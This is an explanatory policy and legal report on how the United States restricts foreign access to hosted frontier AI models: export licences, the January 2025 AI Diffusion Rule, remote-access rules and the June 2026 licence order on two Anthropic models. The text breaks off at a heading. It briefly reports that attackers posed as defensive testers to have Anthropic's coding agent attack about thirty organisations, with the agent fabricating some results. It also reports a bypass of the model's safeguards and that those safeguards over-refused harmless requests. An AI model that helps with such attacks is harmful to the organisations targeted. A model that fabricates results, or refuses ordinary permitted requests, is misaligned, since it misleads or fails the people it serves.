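# Restricting access to advanced AI services: licences, user screening, security certification and cloud-region rules

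## What does it mean to restrict an AI service without banning it?

A hosted AI service is an artificial intelligence model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers and that customers use over the internet. A person who asks a chatbot a question receives an answer but not a copy of the model. The public uses the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this way. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

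A government that fears what people might do with a frontier model can restrict who may use the service without banning it. It can do this through licences, user screening, security certification, and rules on where the computing happens and who controls the site. The United States has used or proposed all four, mostly by stretching export law written for physical goods, so most of the experience to date is American.

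### Why governments want such controls

Cyber-attack is the most immediate concern. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and used the agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's work by hand because its output included fabricated results. The attackers were customers of a hosted service, so Anthropic could notice them.

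Governments also worry that rivals will copy models. A rival can steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the model without the developer. It can also send the hosted service a very large number of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Limits on who may hold an account address distillation but do little to prevent theft.

A state may also restrict access to gain bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, distinguish between a state's ability to cut others off from a network it sits at the hub of and its ability to watch what passes through. Either ability can give the state leverage in a negotiation. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US controls on exports with both civilian and military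 uses, announced a rule on the affiliates of restricted companies. It suspended the rule a month later, after trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026). Using controls this way fits poorly with the security motive, because allies and companies struggle to plan around a restriction that officials may trade away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this criticism of American chip policy under two administrations.

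None of these motives requires a ban, and American law discourages one. The policy statement that follows the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* commits the government to consider the effect on the American economy before using export controls, and to use them "only to the extent necessary". In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised BIS against barring whole countries from rented computing. They argued that a blanket ban would reduce American cloud companies' market share, push China to build its own capability and send customers to less regulated states. They preferred to monitor the heaviest users and cut off particular ones when a danger appeared. Their advice rested partly on the now dated judgement that the models of 2023 had not yet proved dangerous enough to justify stricter controls.

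A restriction can turn into a ban by accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two Anthropic models. The company could not cut off only the users affected, so it switched the models off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the outage lasted 18 days and blames the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks and the lack of remedies proportionate to those risks.

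### From chips to services

A hosted AI service is the last step in a supply chain. Cloud companies rent out the computing power of specialised chips in data centres, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Developers use that power to train a model, which produces a file of weights, and then load the weights onto more chips to answer customers' questions. American controls reached chips in October 2022, weights in January 2025 (though only on paper, under the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule), running models in June 2026 and rented computing in November 2026.

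The links in the AI supply chain differ in how many suppliers a government has to deal with. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000; US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000 and advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, while cloud computing and the use of AI models both score below 1,800. A customer who loses one AI service can therefore find another far more easily than a chipmaker can replace its printing machines. However, the index doesn't account for the firms' nationality, which matters more to a government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier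 systems.

Chips are physical, so customs officers can stop them at a border, but the seller's government loses track of them after the sale. Heim and Egan noted that an exporting state chooses where chips go first but does not directly control whether they are resold, what the buyer computes with them, or whether the buyer keeps computing. The state can impose sanctions for a diversion once somebody discovers it. Members of the US Congress have tried to address part of this problem with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

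Governments have more ways to restrict computing when it is rented, because the cloud company keeps the chips. The company can cut off a customer at any moment, and it already measures usage for billing. Heim and Egan saw these measurements as a way to identify anyone training a very large model. But they show only how much computing a customer uses, so high usage could come from a weapons project or a weather forecast. A customer can also stay below a reporting threshold by splitting the work among several cloud companies.

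Weights are the hardest part to control because anyone who downloads the file can copy it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that publishes them gives up the ability to monitor use, limit its rate, detect abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares the problem to the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. The comparison fits copying the weights better than running them. An encryption program runs on any laptop, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte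 each they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. A government that cannot recall the weights may still have some control over the hardware needed to run them.

The developer of a hosted AI service keeps all the controls it would lose if users could download the model. It can also see more than a company that only rents out computing power, because users' queries reach its servers. It can log queries, refuse some of them, close an account or shut down the service. Chatham House argues for controls on access to hosted services as well as on chips, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have learned to build strong models with less hardware. A government could limit what queries users may run, at what scale and from whom, and could verify who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would then have to get round several barriers at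 once. The proposal assumes that governments coordinate, and Chatham House concedes that separate national regimes would leave gaps for evasion.

### Four instruments

Each instrument settles a different question and calls for different facts.

| Instrument | Question to settle | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Is this transfer permitted? | What moves, where to, who receives it, for what purpose |
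| User screening | Who is the user? | Identity, ownership, sometimes intended use |
| Security certification | Is the holder secure enough? | Physical and digital safeguards, staff procedures, past conduct |
| Cloud-region rule | Where does the computing happen, and who controls the site? | Location, operator and owner of the data centre; in some rules, the customers' parent companies |

The restrictions also differ in who carries them out and what they apply to. Government officials decide on a licence, usually before any transfer takes place. The provider has to screen every customer and repeat the screening as customers change. A certificate covers many transfers to one holder. Under the validated end-user programme, for example, BIS approves a company or facility in advance, and exporters may then supply it with certain items without a licence for each shipment. Approval can end, and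 Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) records that BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the programme at the end of 2025. A region rule applies to the data centre, regardless of who is using it.

In practice governments combine licences, user screening, security certification and cloud-region rules. A rule that BIS published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) allows exporters to seek licences to sell H200-class chips to China, with the other three instruments as conditions. The applicant must certify that the Chinese buyer has adequate security procedures and will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The applicant must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them.

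### The vocabulary of American export control

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are now authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to "items", which include goods, software and technology. "Technology" includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner. The item remains under US jurisdiction after it leaves. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers its movement from one foreign country to another, and BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change of user or use within a single foreign country. For example, sending a server from Texas to Poland is an export, sending it on to Kenya is a re-export, and selling it to another user in Poland is an in-country transfer.

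A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. Because the test for companies depends on where they were set up, an American subsidiary of a Chinese group is not a foreign person. Regulators who care about ownership therefore have to write a separate test for the parent company.

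If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its office, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* apply the rule to tourists, students, researchers and airline crews. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. Showing the same material abroad to a national of a third country is a deemed re-export.

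Many exports need no licence. Where the EAR do require one, a licence exception may apply, meaning a standing permission for transfers that meet published conditions. In either case, BIS warns exporters that a particular user or use can still make a licence necessary. Most dealings with companies on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign parties, need a licence for this reason.

When an exporter does apply, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, whereas under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. The January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class exports to users in China, and BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. Companies seldom apply when they expect to be refused,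 so a presumption of denial prevents far more trade than the refused applications account for.

### One request under four rules

Suppose a Kenyan engineer lives in Warsaw and works for a Polish software company whose parent is headquartered in Singapore. Her program sends a question to an American developer's model, which runs in a data centre in Frankfurt, and receives an answer within seconds.

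The developer exported the model's weights when it sent them from the United States to Frankfurt, whether or not that export needed a licence. BIS would not have counted the transfer as an export if the developer had only stored an encrypted copy there and kept the keys, provided the encryption met federal standards and the storage site was not in a country under a US arms embargo. But a model has to be decrypted to run. The engineer, by contrast, receives only text, not software or source code. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreigners' remote use of American software services had not generally counted as an export, so normally nobody would apply for a licence on her behalf. The June 2026 order departed from this for the two Anthropic models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside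 the United States". Under that wording, her Kenyan passport is enough to exclude her, even though her address is in an allied country.

Her position would change again if her employer lawfully held controlled source code and wanted her to work on it. Showing it to her in Warsaw could be a deemed re-export to Kenya. The EAR allow this without a licence in several cases. The simplest is when the code could go to Kenya without a licence anyway. Another covers a permanent, regular employee if the firm has effective safeguards against diversion, keeps the code within permitted territory, has her sign a non-disclosure agreement and screens her for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries and business relationships there, and BIS presumes that an employee who has them is a risk. This screening goes well beyond nationality,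 but it is possible only because an employer knows its staff. The employer must keep the screening records for at least five years.

The American developer sees only a Polish company's account, a means of payment and a network address. To learn the engineer's nationality, it would have to ask her or her employer, and to learn about the parent in Singapore, it would have to trace the company's ownership. The scheme Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 would not cover her, because it applied only to customers who rented enough computing to train a frontier model, at that time more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Asking a finished model a few questions takes far less computing.

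Certification covers the organisations around the engineer rather than the engineer herself. An inspector might examine the Frankfurt data centre, which holds the weights, or the Polish company, which holds the login credentials. If both pass, her request goes through without any official looking at it. The certificate is evidence that outsiders will find it hard to steal the model or borrow an account, but not evidence about what an authorised employee will ask the model.

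A region rule based only on location would allow the request, since the computing happens in Germany. Newer rules also take ownership into account. BIS (2026) presented its November rule on remote access as a way to stop companies from getting round chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. A parent in Singapore does not trigger the rule. If a group in Shenzhen bought the Polish company, and the company rented chips in Frankfurt as well as querying a model, its share of the computing would count towards the limit.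 The engineer's nationality, workplace and employer would be the same as before, and the duty to seek a licence would fall on the data centre's chip supplier.

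## How does an export licence apply to a model used over the internet?

An export licence permits the transfer of an item, but the user of a hosted AI service receives only text. A government that wants to license such a service has to define which models need a licence and establish that letting a foreigner use one is an export. The United States has tried more than one definition of the covered models since January 2025. In June 2026, the Commerce Department contradicted the advice it had given since 2009 on whether use is an export, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

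### Three ways to write the requirement

The Commerce Department can publish a technical threshold, put a technology in a temporary category while officials decide how to treat it, or write to a single company.

| | Published threshold | Holding category | Letter to one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Entry 4E091 for model weights, January 2025 | Entry 0D521 for image-analysis software, January 2020 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
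| Who needs a licence | Anyone exporting weights above the threshold | Anyone exporting the item described | The company that receives the letter |
| How others learn of it | Official publication | Official publication | Leaks or company statements |
| How long it lasts | Until BIS repeals it | One year, unless BIS extends it | Until the department withdraws it |

### The threshold of January 2025

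BIS published a threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it released a week before President Biden left office. The rule tightened existing controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of what BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* calls "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". BIS wanted the weights of the strongest American models to go abroad only under strict security, and the large chip clusters that can train such models to go only to places with a low risk of diversion.

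The rule divided the world into three tiers. According to Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025), the top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, so the European Union was split between two tiers.

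BIS would normally approve chip licences for top-tier countries and refuse them for bottom-tier ones. Each middle-tier country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure of chip speed), or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could double its quota by giving Washington assurances (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025).

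BIS set no quota for model weights but added an entry for them, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of controlled items. The entry required a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The entry also covered weights that foreign developers produced on chips made with American technology, including versions they had fine-tuned or compressed.

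Allied companies could usually avoid applying for a licence. If a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the top tier, a developer could send it controlled weights under a licence exception. The company had to keep the weights outside the bottom tier, meet security standards and certify that it would not, without permission, rent computing to outsiders for training models above the threshold. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for companies from the other two tiers. A Kenyan company would therefore probably not get permission to hold the weights in Germany, even though a German company could hold them in Kenya. The rule was more lenient about individuals, since permanent, regular employees of allied companies could work with the weights without a deemed-export licence.

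The entry did not cover open weights, or any closed model less powerful than the best open one. In January 2025, King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but each stronger open release would have raised the threshold and freed the closed models below it from control. This exclusion kept BIS from restricting abilities that anyone could already download, but it also meant that a foreign developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

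These licence requirements applied to copies of a model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule did not address whether a model itself is controlled technology. A developer that kept its weights in Virginia could sell the model's answers to customers in Kenya without a licence, and would have needed one only to give a Kenyan company the weights.

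### How the rule ended

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but took eighteen months to repeal it. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties would have begun, BIS told companies in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The release described the rescission as "announced" in its web version and "initiated" in its PDF version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

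By then BIS had already attempted a formal repeal once. In February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and in March it withdrew the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The delay left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the companies operated elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement into the worldwide licence requirement that BIS later declined to enforce. When exporters asked, BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026).

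The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule removed entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes, but kept both a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips. American export law now has no published threshold for model weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, treats entry 4E091 as rescinded by BIS in 2025. According to GAO, the entry was still in force that June. Even so, enforcing it would have helped Commerce little, because it controlled where copies of the weights went, not who could use a model on an American server.

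### A holding category or a letter

BIS has a series of temporary entries, called 0Y521, for items it wants to control but has not yet added to the permanent list. An entry normally requires a licence for every destination except Canada. In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know which models need a licence, and officials would have to look at the question again because entries have a one-year limit. But an entry only identifies the item, so BIS would still need to show that using it remotely is an export.

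An is-informed letter, in which BIS notifies one company that it needs a licence, is faster than a rule and can respond to a danger that a computing threshold misses. The amount of computing used to train a model does not show whether somebody has found a way round its safeguards, and such a discovery is reportedly what alarmed officials in June 2026. However, BIS can send a letter without publishing criteria or inviting comments, so the company's competitors have to guess whether they would receive a similar letter for their own models.

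Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such decisions can become a policy nobody deliberately chose. He distinguishes two tests that officials might apply. An incremental-risk test would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do materially more than they could with models already available. A capability test would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models had it too. Anthropic defended itself on incremental-risk grounds, arguing that other public models could do the same things. The Diffusion Rule had included a simple version of the incremental-risk test by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one.

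Hoefer also takes the capability test seriously, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. The test would also be easier for officials to apply, because they would not need to know what every rival model can do. He objects that Commerce has no published standard connecting findings about a model to particular restrictions. A threshold or a holding category would at least require BIS to write one.

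### Is using a model an export?

BIS answered a similar question in January 2009, when it advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the export regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of hosted software, saying that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server if they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on BIS's website after the June order. BIS may change its interpretation, but companies across the cloud industry had relied on these opinions in building their businesses.

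A hosted AI service fits the old opinions closely. The Harvard Law Review essay describes two theories in the June letter, one about sending or taking the model out of the United States and the other about releasing it to a foreign national. A model on a server in Virginia doesn't leave the country when somebody in Warsaw asks it a question. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The release theory may apply to Anthropic's own engineers, since some of them work with the weights directly.

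Commerce could reply that, because of distillation, access to a model is as good as a copy of it. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled person can, with difficulty, recover source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic but understates the risk, since Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them on a large scale. Still, distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of them, but it is a poor reason to require one for a foreigner's first question.

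In an early analysis of the June order, Rozenshtein raised the possibility that a model's individual answers are controlled technology. If a model gave a user the information needed to build a controlled item, the provider would have released that information to the user. This theory avoids the argument over whether the user receives the model. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the two models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help to build. The theory also creates a practical problem, because a provider cannot tell whether an answer needs a licence until the model has produced it.

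### The two grounds claimed in June 2026

Commerce cited two provisions in its letter to Anthropic. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One example it gives is informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Commerce has good authority for using a letter.

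Commerce's authority for the content of this letter is weaker. Section 4817(b)(1) allows controls on the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of a technology, so it doesn't help Commerce prove that access is an export. It also applies to technologies identified through an interagency process under subsection (a) that includes a public comment period. Commerce would need to show that frontier models, or a wider category that includes them, had been identified this way. It could cite the regulations' definition of "technology", which mentions models, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, when the drafters were almost certainly not thinking of hosted AI.

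The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The section covers any item subject to the regulations, so BIS can use it even if frontier models are not on its control list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the concern about military intelligence.

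However, the June order went well beyond the listed countries and applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The Harvard essay adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could argue that a narrower order would fail because Chinese or Russian agents can open accounts through third countries. That is a real difficulty, but it is a stronger reason for better customer checks than for treating all foreigners as a military-intelligence risk. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly. Section 744.22(b), like section 4817, also applies only if there is an export, re-export or transfer.

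Commerce could have avoided that problem by using a different part of the same regulations. Section 744.6 restricts certain activities of Americans as well as their shipments. It forbids them to support foreign military-intelligence users in the listed countries without a licence, and support includes performing a service. The section would be a more natural basis for stopping Anthropic from serving a Chinese intelligence agency, but it would not justify excluding an engineer in Toronto.

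The Treasury Department's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act might also apply. Its sanctions on Russia under that law already cover some cloud services. However, the Act's Berman Amendment bars restrictions on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Harvard essay considers this route even less secure than export law. It also mentions a possible defence for Anthropic, that the regulations exempt published software. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, that users of a hosted AI service never receive the model. If they never receive it, the developer has not published it to them.

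### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill before Congress, would settle much of this dispute by adding "remote access" to the activities Commerce may regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. For access to qualify, the Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

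This definition would apply whether or not a foreign user receives a copy of anything. It would cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a computer in Virginia, as well as a company in Shanghai. Commerce would still have to identify the item, which could be the model or perhaps the advanced chips that run it, since chips are already controlled goods. The bill would require the department to inform two congressional committees of planned rules and their likely effect on the economy, but the committees could not veto the rules.

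The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, where a companion bill had been pending since December 2025. In June 2026, CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed 13 January as the date of the last action. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it did not become law.

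Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used in June. Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) had already described the law as covering exports of advanced chips but not remote access to them. The inference is limited because only one chamber has passed the bill, and legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about whether it exists. The Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that failed proposals are "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. A judge would probably give more weight to BIS's own advisory opinions.

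BIS's later conduct also suggests that it doubted its power over remote access. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for supplying chips to certain data centres, not for accessing them remotely. If, after the chips arrive, a data centre abroad takes on too much business from the companies the rule targets, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old advisory opinions without overturning them entirely, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". BIS's approach depends on the rules for transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't help Commerce with a model that runs in Virginia.

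Before the June order, Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) considered a system in which developers would need government approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. It concluded that agencies would need new legislation from Congress, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. It also warned that ordinary administrative procedures may be too slow for AI. Officials under that time pressure will be tempted to send letters instead of following those procedures.

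### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer, not Anthropic, challenged the June order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employs developers who work from Canada. It claims it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

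Legion mainly claims that the order exceeds the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the argument that no existing export classification covers access to models hosted in the cloud. That is true of the control list, but section 744.22(b) also applies to unlisted items, so this argument alone would not defeat the order. The claim that Legion's developers received no export is stronger. Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. This would matter if the government relied on its emergency economic powers, but Commerce cited export law, which does not contain the Berman Amendment's exemption for such materials.

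Legion faces procedural obstacles. Because the order was addressed to Anthropic, Legion has to show that the government caused its loss. Legion alleges in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and was obeying the government under threat of enforcement. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Courts can still stop officials who exceed their legal powers or violate the Constitution, but such claims are harder to win.

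The court appears not to have ruled yet, and it may never rule on the main question. The models became available again about a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the case is moot. A court may hear such a case anyway if the government is likely to repeat what it did. If the court dismisses the case, Commerce could use the same theory against another developer without any judge having examined it.

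### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, especially its power to require permission in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. People use AI models to write, do research and obtain information, so a licence requirement for access could restrict speech even if officials only want to prevent hacking.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that his source code was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people use to communicate ideas, from object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, which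 are numbers for a computer to process. They caution that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent and that courts have not settled how far software counts as speech.

Most users of a hosted AI service, however, want its answers rather than its weights. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, though it gives the model no speech rights of its own. On that view, an American company such as Legion has a stronger First Amendment claim than a developer who wants to export weights. Most foreigners abroad cannot make that claim. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

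Mark and Scher reply that a licensing system can be lawful even if it affects speech. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order forbidding a scientist to publish a finding, from an administrative one, such as a requirement to get approval before offering access to a model. Courts presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an administrative restraint if it has proper safeguards.

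This reply works better for a licensing law than for the June letter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide within a short, fixed time and to allow prompt review by a court. Congress could include both requirements in a law on access to AI models. Commerce, however, published no criteria or deadline for Anthropic's licence, and the Export Control Reform Act closes the usual route to judicial review. But a court would first have to decide that access to a model is protected speech and not just the use of a powerful machine. The reported reason for the June order supports the second view. According to the public reports that Mayer Brown cites, the order followed a company's warning that users could bypass the safeguards and have the models find and exploit weaknesses in software.

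## What happened when the United States required a licence for two running models?

From 12 to 30 June 2026, Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

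### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that might help a hacker. Anthropic set them to err on the side of refusal, so they also blocked many harmless requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

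Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with an earlier model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dates its release to April, but *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed its partners a preview version that month. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, also treated the two as separate models in its launch notice, with Mythos 5 going to customers who already had Claude Mythos Preview. The licence requirement therefore came three days, not two months, after the release of Mythos 5.

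Anthropic had involved the government before the launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break the model's safeguards by its own teams, private testers and the American and British governments. Accounts differ on what the US government agreed to. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claims only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. No law required approval, so neither approval nor a lack of objection would have protected the company from a later order.

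### Friday 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also sells its models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

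Senior officials met on Friday morning and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was specific and did not give access to the model's full abilities.

The 90-minute deadline mentioned in several accounts appears to have been an informal ultimatum that expired before any licence requirement existed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing the requirement arrived at 5.21 p.m., by Anthropic's account, and took effect immediately. HSF Kramer, however, describes the 90 minutes as the time Commerce allowed for complying with its directive. Only people on Anthropic's side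 have described the ultimatum, while officials say they spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

AWS announced at 9.26 p.m. that it was cutting off both models, according to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### What needed a licence

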